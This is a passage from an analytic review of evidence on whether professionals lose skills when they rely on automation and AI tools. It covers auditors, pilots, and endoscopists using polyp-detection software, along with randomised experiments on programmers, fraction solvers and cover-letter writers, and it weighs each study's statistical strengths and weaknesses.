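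Managers' right to make exceptions is also poor evidence that they make them well. Before the multinational introduced its program, it ran a pilot with more than 350 trainee candidates and 40 top performers. The company's assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, although its top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. One manager admitted to colleagues that he had "shut out" a candidate as soon as the man walked in. Some of the managers' judgment was therefore probably prejudice. But the pilot is weak evidence too, because it included only 40 top performers, and the company identified them from appraisal scores that other managers had presumably given.

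Professionals may also protect their knowledge by hesitating to put it into a program. *Transforming Dead Knowledge into Living Help* (Karsten, 2024) describes such hesitation at the Danish Institute of Fire and Security Technology, where Karsten was both researcher and employee from April 2017 to January 2019. The fieldwork included 40 interviews and many project meetings.

The institute's fire-safety specialists advise on whether buildings are safe. Two experienced specialists, whom Karsten calls Erik and Petra, knew most of the regulations by heart. Their profession placed more value on knowing when to follow a rule and when to deviate from it to suit a particular building. Specialists learned this from past cases and from constant discussion with colleagues about which risks were acceptable.

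The institute wanted to make this expertise available to architects and other non-experts through two programs. One was an interactive version of the fire regulations. The other would work inside architects' drawing software and assess whether a design was safe enough. Erik and Petra liked the idea of making the rules easier to use, but worried that people would misapply advice when nobody was there to explain it. Erik and Petra also worried that they would "cut off the very branch they were sitting on". The project eventually stagnated.

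The specialists' fear for their jobs does not make their concern about safety less reasonable. But their case is evidence about how experts can delay automation, not about whether they would have stayed skilled if the programs had been used.

### Whether the workers kept the skill or only kept using it

Together, these studies suggest that people preserve what they know by repairing and interpreting a tool's output, shifting their jobs towards work that still needs judgement, sharing what they learn with colleagues, and keeping unusual cases for themselves. The radiologists studied by Lebovitz and colleagues also had to make their own judgement before seeing the program's.

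None of the researchers tested unassisted performance before and after people began to use a tool. The work of Orr's technicians and Kusterer's machine operators at least offers an indirect test, which is whether the copier or cone machine runs afterwards. The newer studies lack even this check, because Lebovitz and colleagues did not know which diagnoses were right, and Faulconbridge and colleagues did not assess the quality of anyone's advice.

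Continued use of a skill is still some evidence that workers have kept it. If people lose skills because they stop practising, those who practise every day should mostly keep them. This reasoning works well for the radiologists, who made a complete diagnosis each time, but less well for people who only interpret a program's results, because interpreting results is a different skill from producing them. For example, an auditor who reviews a list of suspicious transactions practises judging whether a transaction is a problem, but not finding it among thousands of others.

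The newer studies also concentrate on people who were already experts. All 40 radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study were licensed doctors or senior fellows with job offers. Students and residents often sat beside the radiologists, who quizzed them and explained their reasoning aloud. This is how tacit knowledge is supposed to pass from one generation to the next, but the researchers did not track what the trainees learned. Orr's and Kusterer's accounts are better on this point because they describe how workers learn from their colleagues.

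Veterans observed for a short time are the least likely to show a loss of skill. In the invented example from earlier, a veteran who loses 60% of her practice sees her skill fall only from 100 to 94 in the first year. An observer who spent ten months with her would probably not notice the decline.

The tools may also have been too weak to displace the skill. The lung and breast programs marked many spots that radiologists considered harmless. Kira found clauses and InFlo found transactions, but people still gave the advice. When a law firm partner told Faulconbridge and colleagues that professional judgement involved something "no machine can ever do", language models that can draft legal documents were not yet in common use. By 2023, lawyers at Allen & Overy were preparing advice with a chatbot that used the technology behind ChatGPT.

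Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds physicians' performance in radiology, while the number of radiologists keeps growing and should rise by at least 26% over the next three decades. This growth is good for radiologists' jobs, but it doesn't show how well they will be able to work without AI, since a hospital can employ more radiologists and have each of them rely on it more.

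Better tools weaken some ways of preserving skill more than others. Suppose a professional handles 50 cases a day with a program that gets one case in five wrong. If she catches every error, she has ten cases a day to work out for herself. If the program improves to one error in 500 cases, she has one such case every two working weeks. Repairing the program's output and handling the exceptions then give her hardly any practice, which is the situation Bainbridge described. Colleagues also share fewer stories, because they have fewer puzzling cases to talk about.

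If she judged each case before seeing the program's answer, she would still judge 50 cases a day herself, however good the program became. But this would be harder to justify, because her employer would be paying for 50 judgements, nearly all of which confirmed the program's answer.

### Expertise that a test of isolated tasks would miss

In *Relational Expertise*, Pakarinen and Huising (2025) argue from a synthesis of earlier studies that expertise depends on a professional's relations with other people. They object to forecasts that treat it as something inside an individual's head, which a machine could acquire and perform equally well. On the Journal of Management Studies website, they note that some forecasts put teachers, judges and arbitrators among those most at risk from generative AI, and they reject this way of thinking about professional work.

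The case studies contain many examples of expertise in working with other people. One of the pediatric radiologists gave more weight to the bones near the fingertips, but knew that the endocrinologists who would read her report preferred other bones. The Danish specialists had to agree on acceptable risks with architects, fire brigades and building owners, and spent much of their time in meetings presenting what they knew in a form each group could use. Some of this expertise is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Giving the radiologist a stack of X-rays to read, or the specialists a written exam on the building code, would not measure it.

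Tests of isolated tasks may therefore underestimate what professionals still know. They may also overestimate the harm from a loss of skill, since someone who has become slower alone may still do well with a colleague nearby. Pakarinen and Huising's argument is a good reason to be careful when using test scores to make predictions about a whole profession.

The Finnish accountants at AccComp had clients, colleagues and the tax office to talk to, but their errors still went unnoticed for months. The errors occurred during their ordinary work, so an artificial test can't explain them. Having other people to talk to is therefore a poor reason to assume that workers still have the skill.

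A professional's relationship with a client can also outlast the knowledge it was based on. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2026), a comparative field study, examines experts who, like the German bank's loan consultants, can no longer overrule an AI system but must still present its decisions to clients. Such experts may become very good at explaining, but their clients will find it hard to tell whether the expert understands the case, since clients go to an expert because they cannot judge the matter themselves.

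Researchers could answer the relational objection by testing whole cases. They might give an accountant a client's incomplete file, the client's telephone number and a week to work without a program, with permission to consult anyone. They would check whether the accounts were correct and whether the accountant had found an error planted in the file. Because the result would also reflect her colleagues' skill, the test would measure the firm realistically but any one person only noisily. At AccComp, researchers could usefully have run the test twice, the second time while the colleague who kept up with the rules was away.

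## Professionals measured without their tools: auditors, pilots and endoscopists

Researchers have measured how auditors, pilots and endoscopists perform without the tools they normally use. These studies come closer to measuring retained skill than interviews can, but none combines tests before and after the tool arrived with a comparison group that never had it.

### Auditors without their audit software

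Large audit firms give their staff an audit support system, software that guides them through an audit and advises them on decisions. Some firms build in more advice than others. *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008) compared long-term users of these systems at three major international firms. Working without the system, the auditors listed the main business risks common to clients in an industry they knew. An auditor who specialised in supermarkets, for example, might list spoiled stock and price wars. Auditors whose usual system offered little support listed more of the relevant risks than those whose system offered more.

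The result fits the theory of technology dominance, but it comes from a single test, which can't show why an auditor listed few risks. She may have forgotten the others, never learned them, or known less than her counterparts when she was hired. Sutton and colleagues cite the study as evidence that restrictive systems hold back accountants' learning early in their careers, which would mean the skills never fully formed. Later in the same article, they list it among deskilling effects, as an "inability" to perform audit tasks. "Inability" is too strong, because the auditors did the task but produced shorter lists.

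Firms also choose their software, and the choice may reflect other differences that affect what auditors know. Dowling and Leech (2007), in *Audit support systems and decision aids*, studied the systems of five international firms and defined a system's restrictiveness partly by "audit structure", roughly how far a firm prescribes the steps of an audit. A firm that prescribes more may hire people who are comfortable following procedures and spend less time teaching them how clients make money. Its auditors would then list fewer risks even without the software. A more useful study would test auditors at one firm before and after it replaced a permissive system with a restrictive one. Testing more auditors in the existing comparison would not solve the problem, because there would still be only three firms.

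Listing risks from memory also tests only declarative knowledge, and an auditor who leaves out a risk may still recognise it in a client's books. *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge* (Axelsen, 2012) reports that auditors who depend more on decision aids, and have used them for longer, have less declarative and procedural knowledge. This evidence is qualitative, so it cannot show how large the difference is. Auditors may also be poor judges of the difference. Sutton and colleagues describe a later case study in which new auditors felt they knew far more with their firm's system than they would have without it.

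### Pilots without the autopilot

Bainbridge expected people who supervise automatic systems to become worse both at manual control and at understanding what the system is doing. Research on airline pilots supports the second prediction more than the first. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues in which pilots' hand-flying skill had held up fairly well. Their ability to keep track of the aircraft's situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next had declined more.

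Most professionals' work is more like these thinking tasks than like flying by hand. An accountant, for example, has to notice that two figures disagree and work out why. The study also suggests that a test of one skill can miss the loss of another. An examiner who only tested whether pilots could hold a steady course by hand might conclude that automation had not harmed their skills.

Colonoscopy requires both manual control and judgement. The software that researchers have studied helps doctors look for abnormalities, but doctors still steer the scope.

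### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects the bowel wall while pulling the tube back. The doctor is looking for polyps, which are growths on the wall, and especially for adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is:

colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies

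Higher adenoma detection rates are associated with fewer cancers in later years, so hospitals use the rate to measure quality. It is also convenient for studying skill, because researchers can calculate it from routine procedure records. But the rate also depends on the patients. Men and older people have more adenomas, so a doctor's rate can fall simply because the clinic has started to see younger patients.

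Computer-aided detection software analyses the live colonoscopy video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still moves the camera, decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and removes it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with the software and 36.7% without it. Results from routine practice are less consistent. In a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, the rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not keep the software.

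### A fall in unassisted detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI colonoscopy software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, following a random schedule. The researchers compared procedures from the days when it was off with those from the three months before installation. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation to give doctors time to get used to the software.

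The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres and rose for only four of the doctors.

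The researchers also express the result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding an adenoma in the two periods. The odds were 226 to 569 before the software and 145 to 503 afterwards:

(145 ÷ 503) ÷ (226 ÷ 569) = 0.73

Some doctors find more adenomas than others, and they did different numbers of procedures in each period, so the researchers used a mixed model, which allows each doctor a different starting level. The model gives an odds ratio of 0.70, where 1 would mean no change. Adjusting for the patients' sex, age and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, changes it to 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

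Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when software marked the polyps. They also cite research on breast X-rays in which readers detected less when they expected help from a computer.

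A change in attention would explain the speed of the decline better than forgetting would. These doctors had decades of practice and still worked without the software in 648 of the 1,382 later procedures that the researchers counted, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Inattention is no better for the patient than forgetting, but it may be much easier to correct.

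### Other explanations for the fall

The patients in the two periods differed slightly. The later group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but it was also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for sex and age hardly changed the odds ratio. However, the researchers could not adjust for differences they had not recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones. Zhou thinks that differences between the groups probably still affect the result. She adds that the article does not make clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to procedures with or without the software.

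The mix of patients may have changed because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting lists may have had a different risk of adenomas from those the centres saw in the autumn.

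The results from days with the software also make the fall harder to interpret. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), which is higher than on days without the software but lower than the 28.4% before they had it. If the software helps and the patients were comparable, the assisted rate should have been higher than 28.4%. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that the software could not make up the difference. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or the shortfall of about three points may be due to chance.

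Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from the same figures that trials comparing procedures with and without the software exaggerate its benefit if doctors who have it become less attentive on the days without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used the software.

The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends pulling the tube back and inspecting the wall. Doctors who hurry are likely to find fewer polyps. If the doctors hurried on the later days without the software, because the clinics were busier or they found unaided work tedious, the detection rate could have fallen without any loss of ability. Withdrawal times would have helped to show whether this happened.

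Three months is a short time in which to establish a doctor's normal rate. A centre that does unusually well one autumn will tend to do worse afterwards, with or without new software, because of regression to the mean. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, did fall furthest, by 12.1 percentage points. The fall was also concentrated in a few doctors. The combined rate of the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them examined by the women. A result that depends so heavily on five people could easily turn out differently elsewhere. The second period was also too short to show whether the decline would have continued, levelled off or reversed.

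The study's other outcomes only partly support critics such as Margondai and colleagues, who consider them difficult to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance and could be chance, but it was a fall of a fifth, about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous ones, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. This is better evidence against a serious loss, since doctors most need to find these, but they found only about 49 in the first period and 41 in the second. Such small numbers are compatible with a fall, or a rise, of nearly half.

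The study also left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that including these lesions might have shown a larger decline.

In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue more optimistically that doctors may reallocate their skill, a form of reskilling. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps on the screen can concentrate on bringing the whole bowel wall into view, including its blind spots. But the study did not measure how much of the wall the doctors examined, and if they had become better at exposing it, they should also have found more adenomas on days without the software. The letter's practical advice, which does not depend on this interpretation, is that hospitals should record detection with and without AI separately and schedule periods of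 work with the software off.

In their reply, Budzyń and his two colleagues describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials. They compare their result to a 2016 study of pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, which they cite as evidence that excessive automation has reduced manual flying skill. That conclusion is more pessimistic than Casner's, so the evidence from aviation is also inconclusive.

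### No clear loss in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Mori had also worked on the Polish study, so the two results do not come from competing research groups.

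The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp measuring 5 mm or more. Doctors estimate the size during the procedure, so this measure requires no laboratory analysis, but some may give larger estimates than others. The measure includes serrated polyps, which the Polish study left out, and excludes all polyps under 5 mm.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Before the software | Later, without it | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
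|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

All three odds ratios come from mixed models. The Norwegian ones are univariable, so they account for differences between doctors but not for changes in the patients.

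While they had the software, the inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of procedures, up from 31.9%. The experienced doctors did not benefit, and their rate was 26.7%.

The inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from an original 31.9% to 36.3% after the software was removed, yet their odds ratio is close to 1. This is because some of them did far more procedures than others in the last phase. Three did only 14, 17 and 25, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%, because the better detectors did more of the procedures.

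The ratio of 1.03 also does not prove that the software did these doctors no harm. Their patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should have raised the detection rate, so the ratio, which is not adjusted for them, may hide a small decline. The last phase also came an average of 17 months after the first. Doctors early in their careers might have improved in that time, so a level detection rate could mean that they missed some learning. They may equally have reached a plateau, since Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stayed the same after their first 300 colonoscopies. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison group of similar doctors who never used the software.

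Pedersen and colleagues also classify six individual doctors as deskilled, five as upskilled and two as unchanged between the first and last phases. These labels mean little, because individual rates vary a lot by chance. A doctor whose true rate is 30% could easily record anything from 21% to 39% over 100 procedures.

### Comparing the Polish and Norwegian results

For experienced doctors, the two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside the Norwegian interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a loss of that size. But the two studies' intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, and a true ratio in that range would be compatible with both. Pedersen and colleagues observed no significant deskilling, but they cannot exclude a decline of five percentage points, since an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean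 a fall from the Norwegian doctors' 28.3% to about 23%.

A rough calculation shows whether chance could explain the gap between the estimates. The natural logarithms of the two odds ratios are −0.37 and −0.07, a difference of 0.30. The widths of the confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.10, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.13² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.16

The difference between the two studies' results is about 1.8 times its standard error. Statisticians usually want a difference to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance, so the results may differ partly by luck.

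The two studies also measured different things. Detection software mainly helps doctors find small polyps, so that is probably the skill most at risk. Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps under 5 mm, so they could have missed such a loss. The Polish doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before. Both results would make sense if doctors became worse at noticing small polyps but not large ones. Neither study can confirm this, but researchers could check it by reporting unassisted detection separately for each size of polyp.

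Losing a tool on some days may also affect people differently from losing it altogether. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the software, and someone used to seeing a box around each polyp may carry that habit into a day when no boxes appear. The Norwegian doctors no longer had the software at all, and they had time to readjust, since the experienced doctors' last phase came on average about four months after the phase with the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the tool is gone.

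Their figures cannot confirm this, because the average for the whole phase could hide a dip in the first weeks. Each doctor's first 20 or 30 procedures after giving up the software would be more informative, but a reliable answer would require many more than 13 doctors.

A less reassuring explanation for the Norwegian result is that the experienced doctors may never have relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance. Doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it, so the trial is weak evidence about what would happen to experienced doctors who came to trust a better one.

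The Norwegian trial is more relevant to a hospital whose software licence has run out, and the Polish study is more relevant to one that has the software in only some of its rooms.

### Three years of mixed use in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre of the second type, which had installed detection software in half of its endoscopy units. From January 2021 to December 2023, its doctors performed procedures both with and without the software. The researchers matched 2,356 patients who had a procedure with the software to 2,356 similar patients who had one without it.

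The researchers tracked the doctors' performance with a cumulative sum, a running score that rises when doctors do better than a target and falls when they do worse. In a simple version with a target of 25%, the score goes up by 0.75 when a doctor finds an adenoma during a procedure and down by 0.25 when the doctor doesn't. A doctor who finds adenomas in a quarter of procedures ends up at zero.

Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived improved even in procedures without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change in unassisted procedures. Moving between assisted and unassisted work therefore does not always reduce unassisted detection, which weakens the case for generalizing from the Polish result.

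But doctors can improve for many reasons in three years, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and the study had no group of doctors who worked without the software throughout. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but acknowledges that it covered only one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software among its authors. The editorial is wrong to place the decline in the Polish study especially among less experienced endoscopists, because all 19 doctors in that study were veterans.

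Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying pattern in the Japanese data, where doctors found more of the most serious lesions in procedures without the software. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. They also doubt whether finding more tiny adenomas prevents cancer. If it doesn't, the adenoma detection rate could become a poorer measure of a doctor's quality as the software spreads.

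In the matched groups, which were the same size, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. The counts for high-grade adenomas, whose cells are more abnormal, were similar, at 79 without it and 72 with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers point out that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly need software to see them. They think unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. That is plausible, but it also weakens their study, because if the matching left differences large enough to nearly double the number of cancers in one group, other hidden differences could have affected the detection rates.

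Their exchange is about harm while doctors use the software, which is a separate question from skill loss.

### Doctors who learned with the software

Studies of experienced professionals cannot show how the software affects people who train with it from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six new endoscopists at a single Polish centre, three trained with detection software and three without it. The training required at least 500 supervised procedures. They then examined each doctor's first 1,000 unassisted procedures after training.

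The doctors who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more serrated lesions (12.5% against 7.1%). They appeared to spend about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of procedures.

Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's false alarms were useful. Trainees had to check each marked spot, which may have given them a habit of careful inspection that they kept when the software was off. If so, *q* in the simple rule of practice and forgetting would be above 1, meaning that assisted work taught more than unassisted work. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors kept no such benefit, but they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they got the software, and habits may be easier to form when a doctor is first learning.

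Only six doctors performed the 6,000 procedures, so the evidence is weaker than the number of procedures suggests. Orzeszko and colleagues give a confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points for the difference in adenoma detection, but their calculation treats the procedures as independent. Careful doctors are likely to be careful in all 1,000 of their procedures. Six doctors can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if the three who trained with the software had all outperformed the other three, a random division would produce that result one time in 20.

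The division was not random either. The doctors may have had different mentors, and the researchers had no detection rates from the training period. They cite earlier work in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With that much variation between individuals, a five-point gap could easily reflect which three doctors happened to train with the software.

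## Randomised experiments on learning and performance after AI is removed

Experimenters can avoid the weaknesses of Orzeszko and colleagues' study by randomly assigning many people to work with or without AI, then giving everyone the same test without it. Random assignment spreads talent, experience and motivation roughly evenly between the groups, so if their scores differ by more than chance would produce, the AI is probably the cause.

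The results of these experiments conflict. Programmers and people solving fractions did worse when tested without AI if they had previously worked with it, while people practising cover letters did better. This is partly because the comparison groups, which worked without AI, learned very different amounts.

### What a lower score means

Suppose trainees can solve 60% of a set of tax cases. They spend an afternoon practising, half of them with AI. On a test without AI a week later, those who practised with AI solve 65% and the others solve 75%. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this difference of −10 points a transfer effect. The trainees who used AI learned less than the others, but they did not get worse, since they improved by 5 points instead of 15.

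If people who practised with AI score lower once it is removed than people who practised unaided, this is therefore evidence that they learned less, but not, by itself, that they lost skills they already had. Trattner recommends adding a third group that does not practise at all, which would show whether working with AI taught people anything.

Trattner distinguishes the transfer effect from the "tool-removal cost", which is how much better people do with the tool than without it at a given time. If the trainees who practised with AI could solve 90% of the cases with it and 65% without it, their removal cost would be 25 points. That figure depends heavily on how good the tool is, and it would be high even for a novice on her first day. A sharp drop when AI is removed is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the people who had AI also do worse than those who never had it.

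### Programmers who had to learn a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and code that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

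Everyone received instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, covering Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference is large, at 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user scored below about three quarters of the group without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check code written by AI.

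The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the group without AI much of what the quiz tested.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they used the assistant:

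| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
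| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the 67% averaged by the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to a pattern of use, so these results do not show that AI does no harm to people who ask it the right questions. More capable or more curious programmers may have chosen to ask about concepts, and they might have scored well above 67% without AI. A fair comparison would match these 12 with the programmers in the group without AI who would have used it the same way, but nobody knows who they were. The groups are also tiny, and the best score comes from only two people.

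Participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not predict their later skill. The gap between the groups could have closed if the programmers without AI soon forgot what they had learned. It could also have widened, because psychologists have found that effortful practice can produce better long-term memory than easy practice. The quiz did not include writing code, so it did not measure how well either group could have used Trio in a new program.

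The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they hand the whole problem to AI, but disputes other conclusions. About half of the AI group retyped at least some of the assistant's code instead of pasting it, which slowed them down without improving their scores. Goedecke calculates that the rest worked about 25% faster than the programmers without AI. The participants also had little reason to learn a library they might never use again, and GPT-4o was already an old model.

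Goedecke also argues that someone who learns less from each task may learn as much overall by completing more tasks. The quiz scores give a rough idea of how many more. In the simple rule of practice and forgetting given earlier, *q* is how much assisted work teaches compared with unassisted work. If the participants would have scored zero before the tasks, *q* is 50/67, or about 0.75, and an AI user would have to complete a third more tasks to learn as much. But most of them had written similar programs with another library and could surely have answered some questions beforehand. If they would have scored 20%, then:

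*q* = (50 − 20) / (67 − 20) ≈ 0.64

They would then need to complete more than 1.5 times as many tasks. A 25% increase in speed would not be enough in either case, though a much larger increase might be.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12 problems, some had a chat assistant that already knew the solutions, so they could get each one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others.

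That gap is exaggerated because the comparison group lost many of its weakest members to exclusions. To keep only participants who could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who could not do fractions failed this check without AI, but could pass it with AI by copying the assistant's answers. After all exclusions, 97% of the AI group remained, compared with 74% of the comparison group.

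In the second experiment, with 667 people, Liu and colleagues fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The two groups then lost similar shares of their members, and the gap shrank to six percentage points, with the AI group at 71% and the control group at 77%. This is the better estimate for fractions, and it is about a third of the gap in the first experiment. In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading-comprehension questions. The AI group got 76% of the final questions right, against 89% for the control group.

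The AI group may have scored lower because the comparison group had practised more, having worked through the earlier problems unaided and seen the correct solution after each mistake. Forgetting cannot explain the gap, since adults do not forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. The AI group also skipped more of the final problems, although in the second experiment this difference could be due to chance. If people would have solved every problem they skipped, the extra skipping would account for about half of the gap in each experiment.

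Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. Budzyń and colleagues proposed a similar loss of motivation and focus among the Polish endoscopists. But participants in the fraction experiments received the same pay however well they did and could skip problems without penalty. An accountant with a tax return to file has much more reason to persist.

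In the second experiment, the lower scores were concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. This resembles Shen and Tamkin's result in a much larger sample, and it has the same weakness. People who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group. The AI could hardly have caused that, so these people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Similar differences could explain some or all of the 12-point gap between the comparison group and the people who asked for answers. The groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but its three easy problems may not have detected such differences.

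### Cover letters and learning from examples

In *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues found that AI can improve a skill even though people put in less effort. They gave 2,238 people a short lesson in five principles of professional writing, such as keeping a text short and making it easy to read. Some participants then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that revised it according to the principles. Others practised alone or did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

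People who had practised with AI typed much less, but their test letters scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those of people who practised alone. A day later the difference was 0.41. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, about 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more.

People who had practised alone, with no feedback or model to follow, wrote no better on the second day than people who had not practised at all. By contrast, Liu and colleagues showed people the correct solution after each mistake, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers saw an error message when their code failed. People who used AI therefore did worse than those who practised with feedback, but better than those who practised without feedback.

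Lira and colleagues also tested the AI tool against better alternatives, and the result shows that the comparison group cannot be the whole explanation. They gave 2,997 people either the AI tool, a web search for examples and tips, or personal feedback from one of 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years of experience. On the later test without help, the AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the editor group.

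However, raters scored the letters on the five principles that the tool applied, which favours people who had just seen the tool apply them. When other raters chose which of two applicants to interview, the AI group and the editors' group did equally well. The AI group's advantage over people who had practised alone also looks modest on this broader measure, since raters chose its letters 54% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had practised alone.

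In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised, without practising, improved as much as people who practised with the tool. This suggests that the tool helped by giving people short sentences and clear headings to imitate. AI may therefore teach best where the finished work shows the method, as a letter does but the answer to a fraction problem, such as 5/16, does not. The method is less visible in much professional work. A junior who sees a depreciation figure or a diagnosis has to ask for the reasoning behind it or work it out.

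### Remembering an answer

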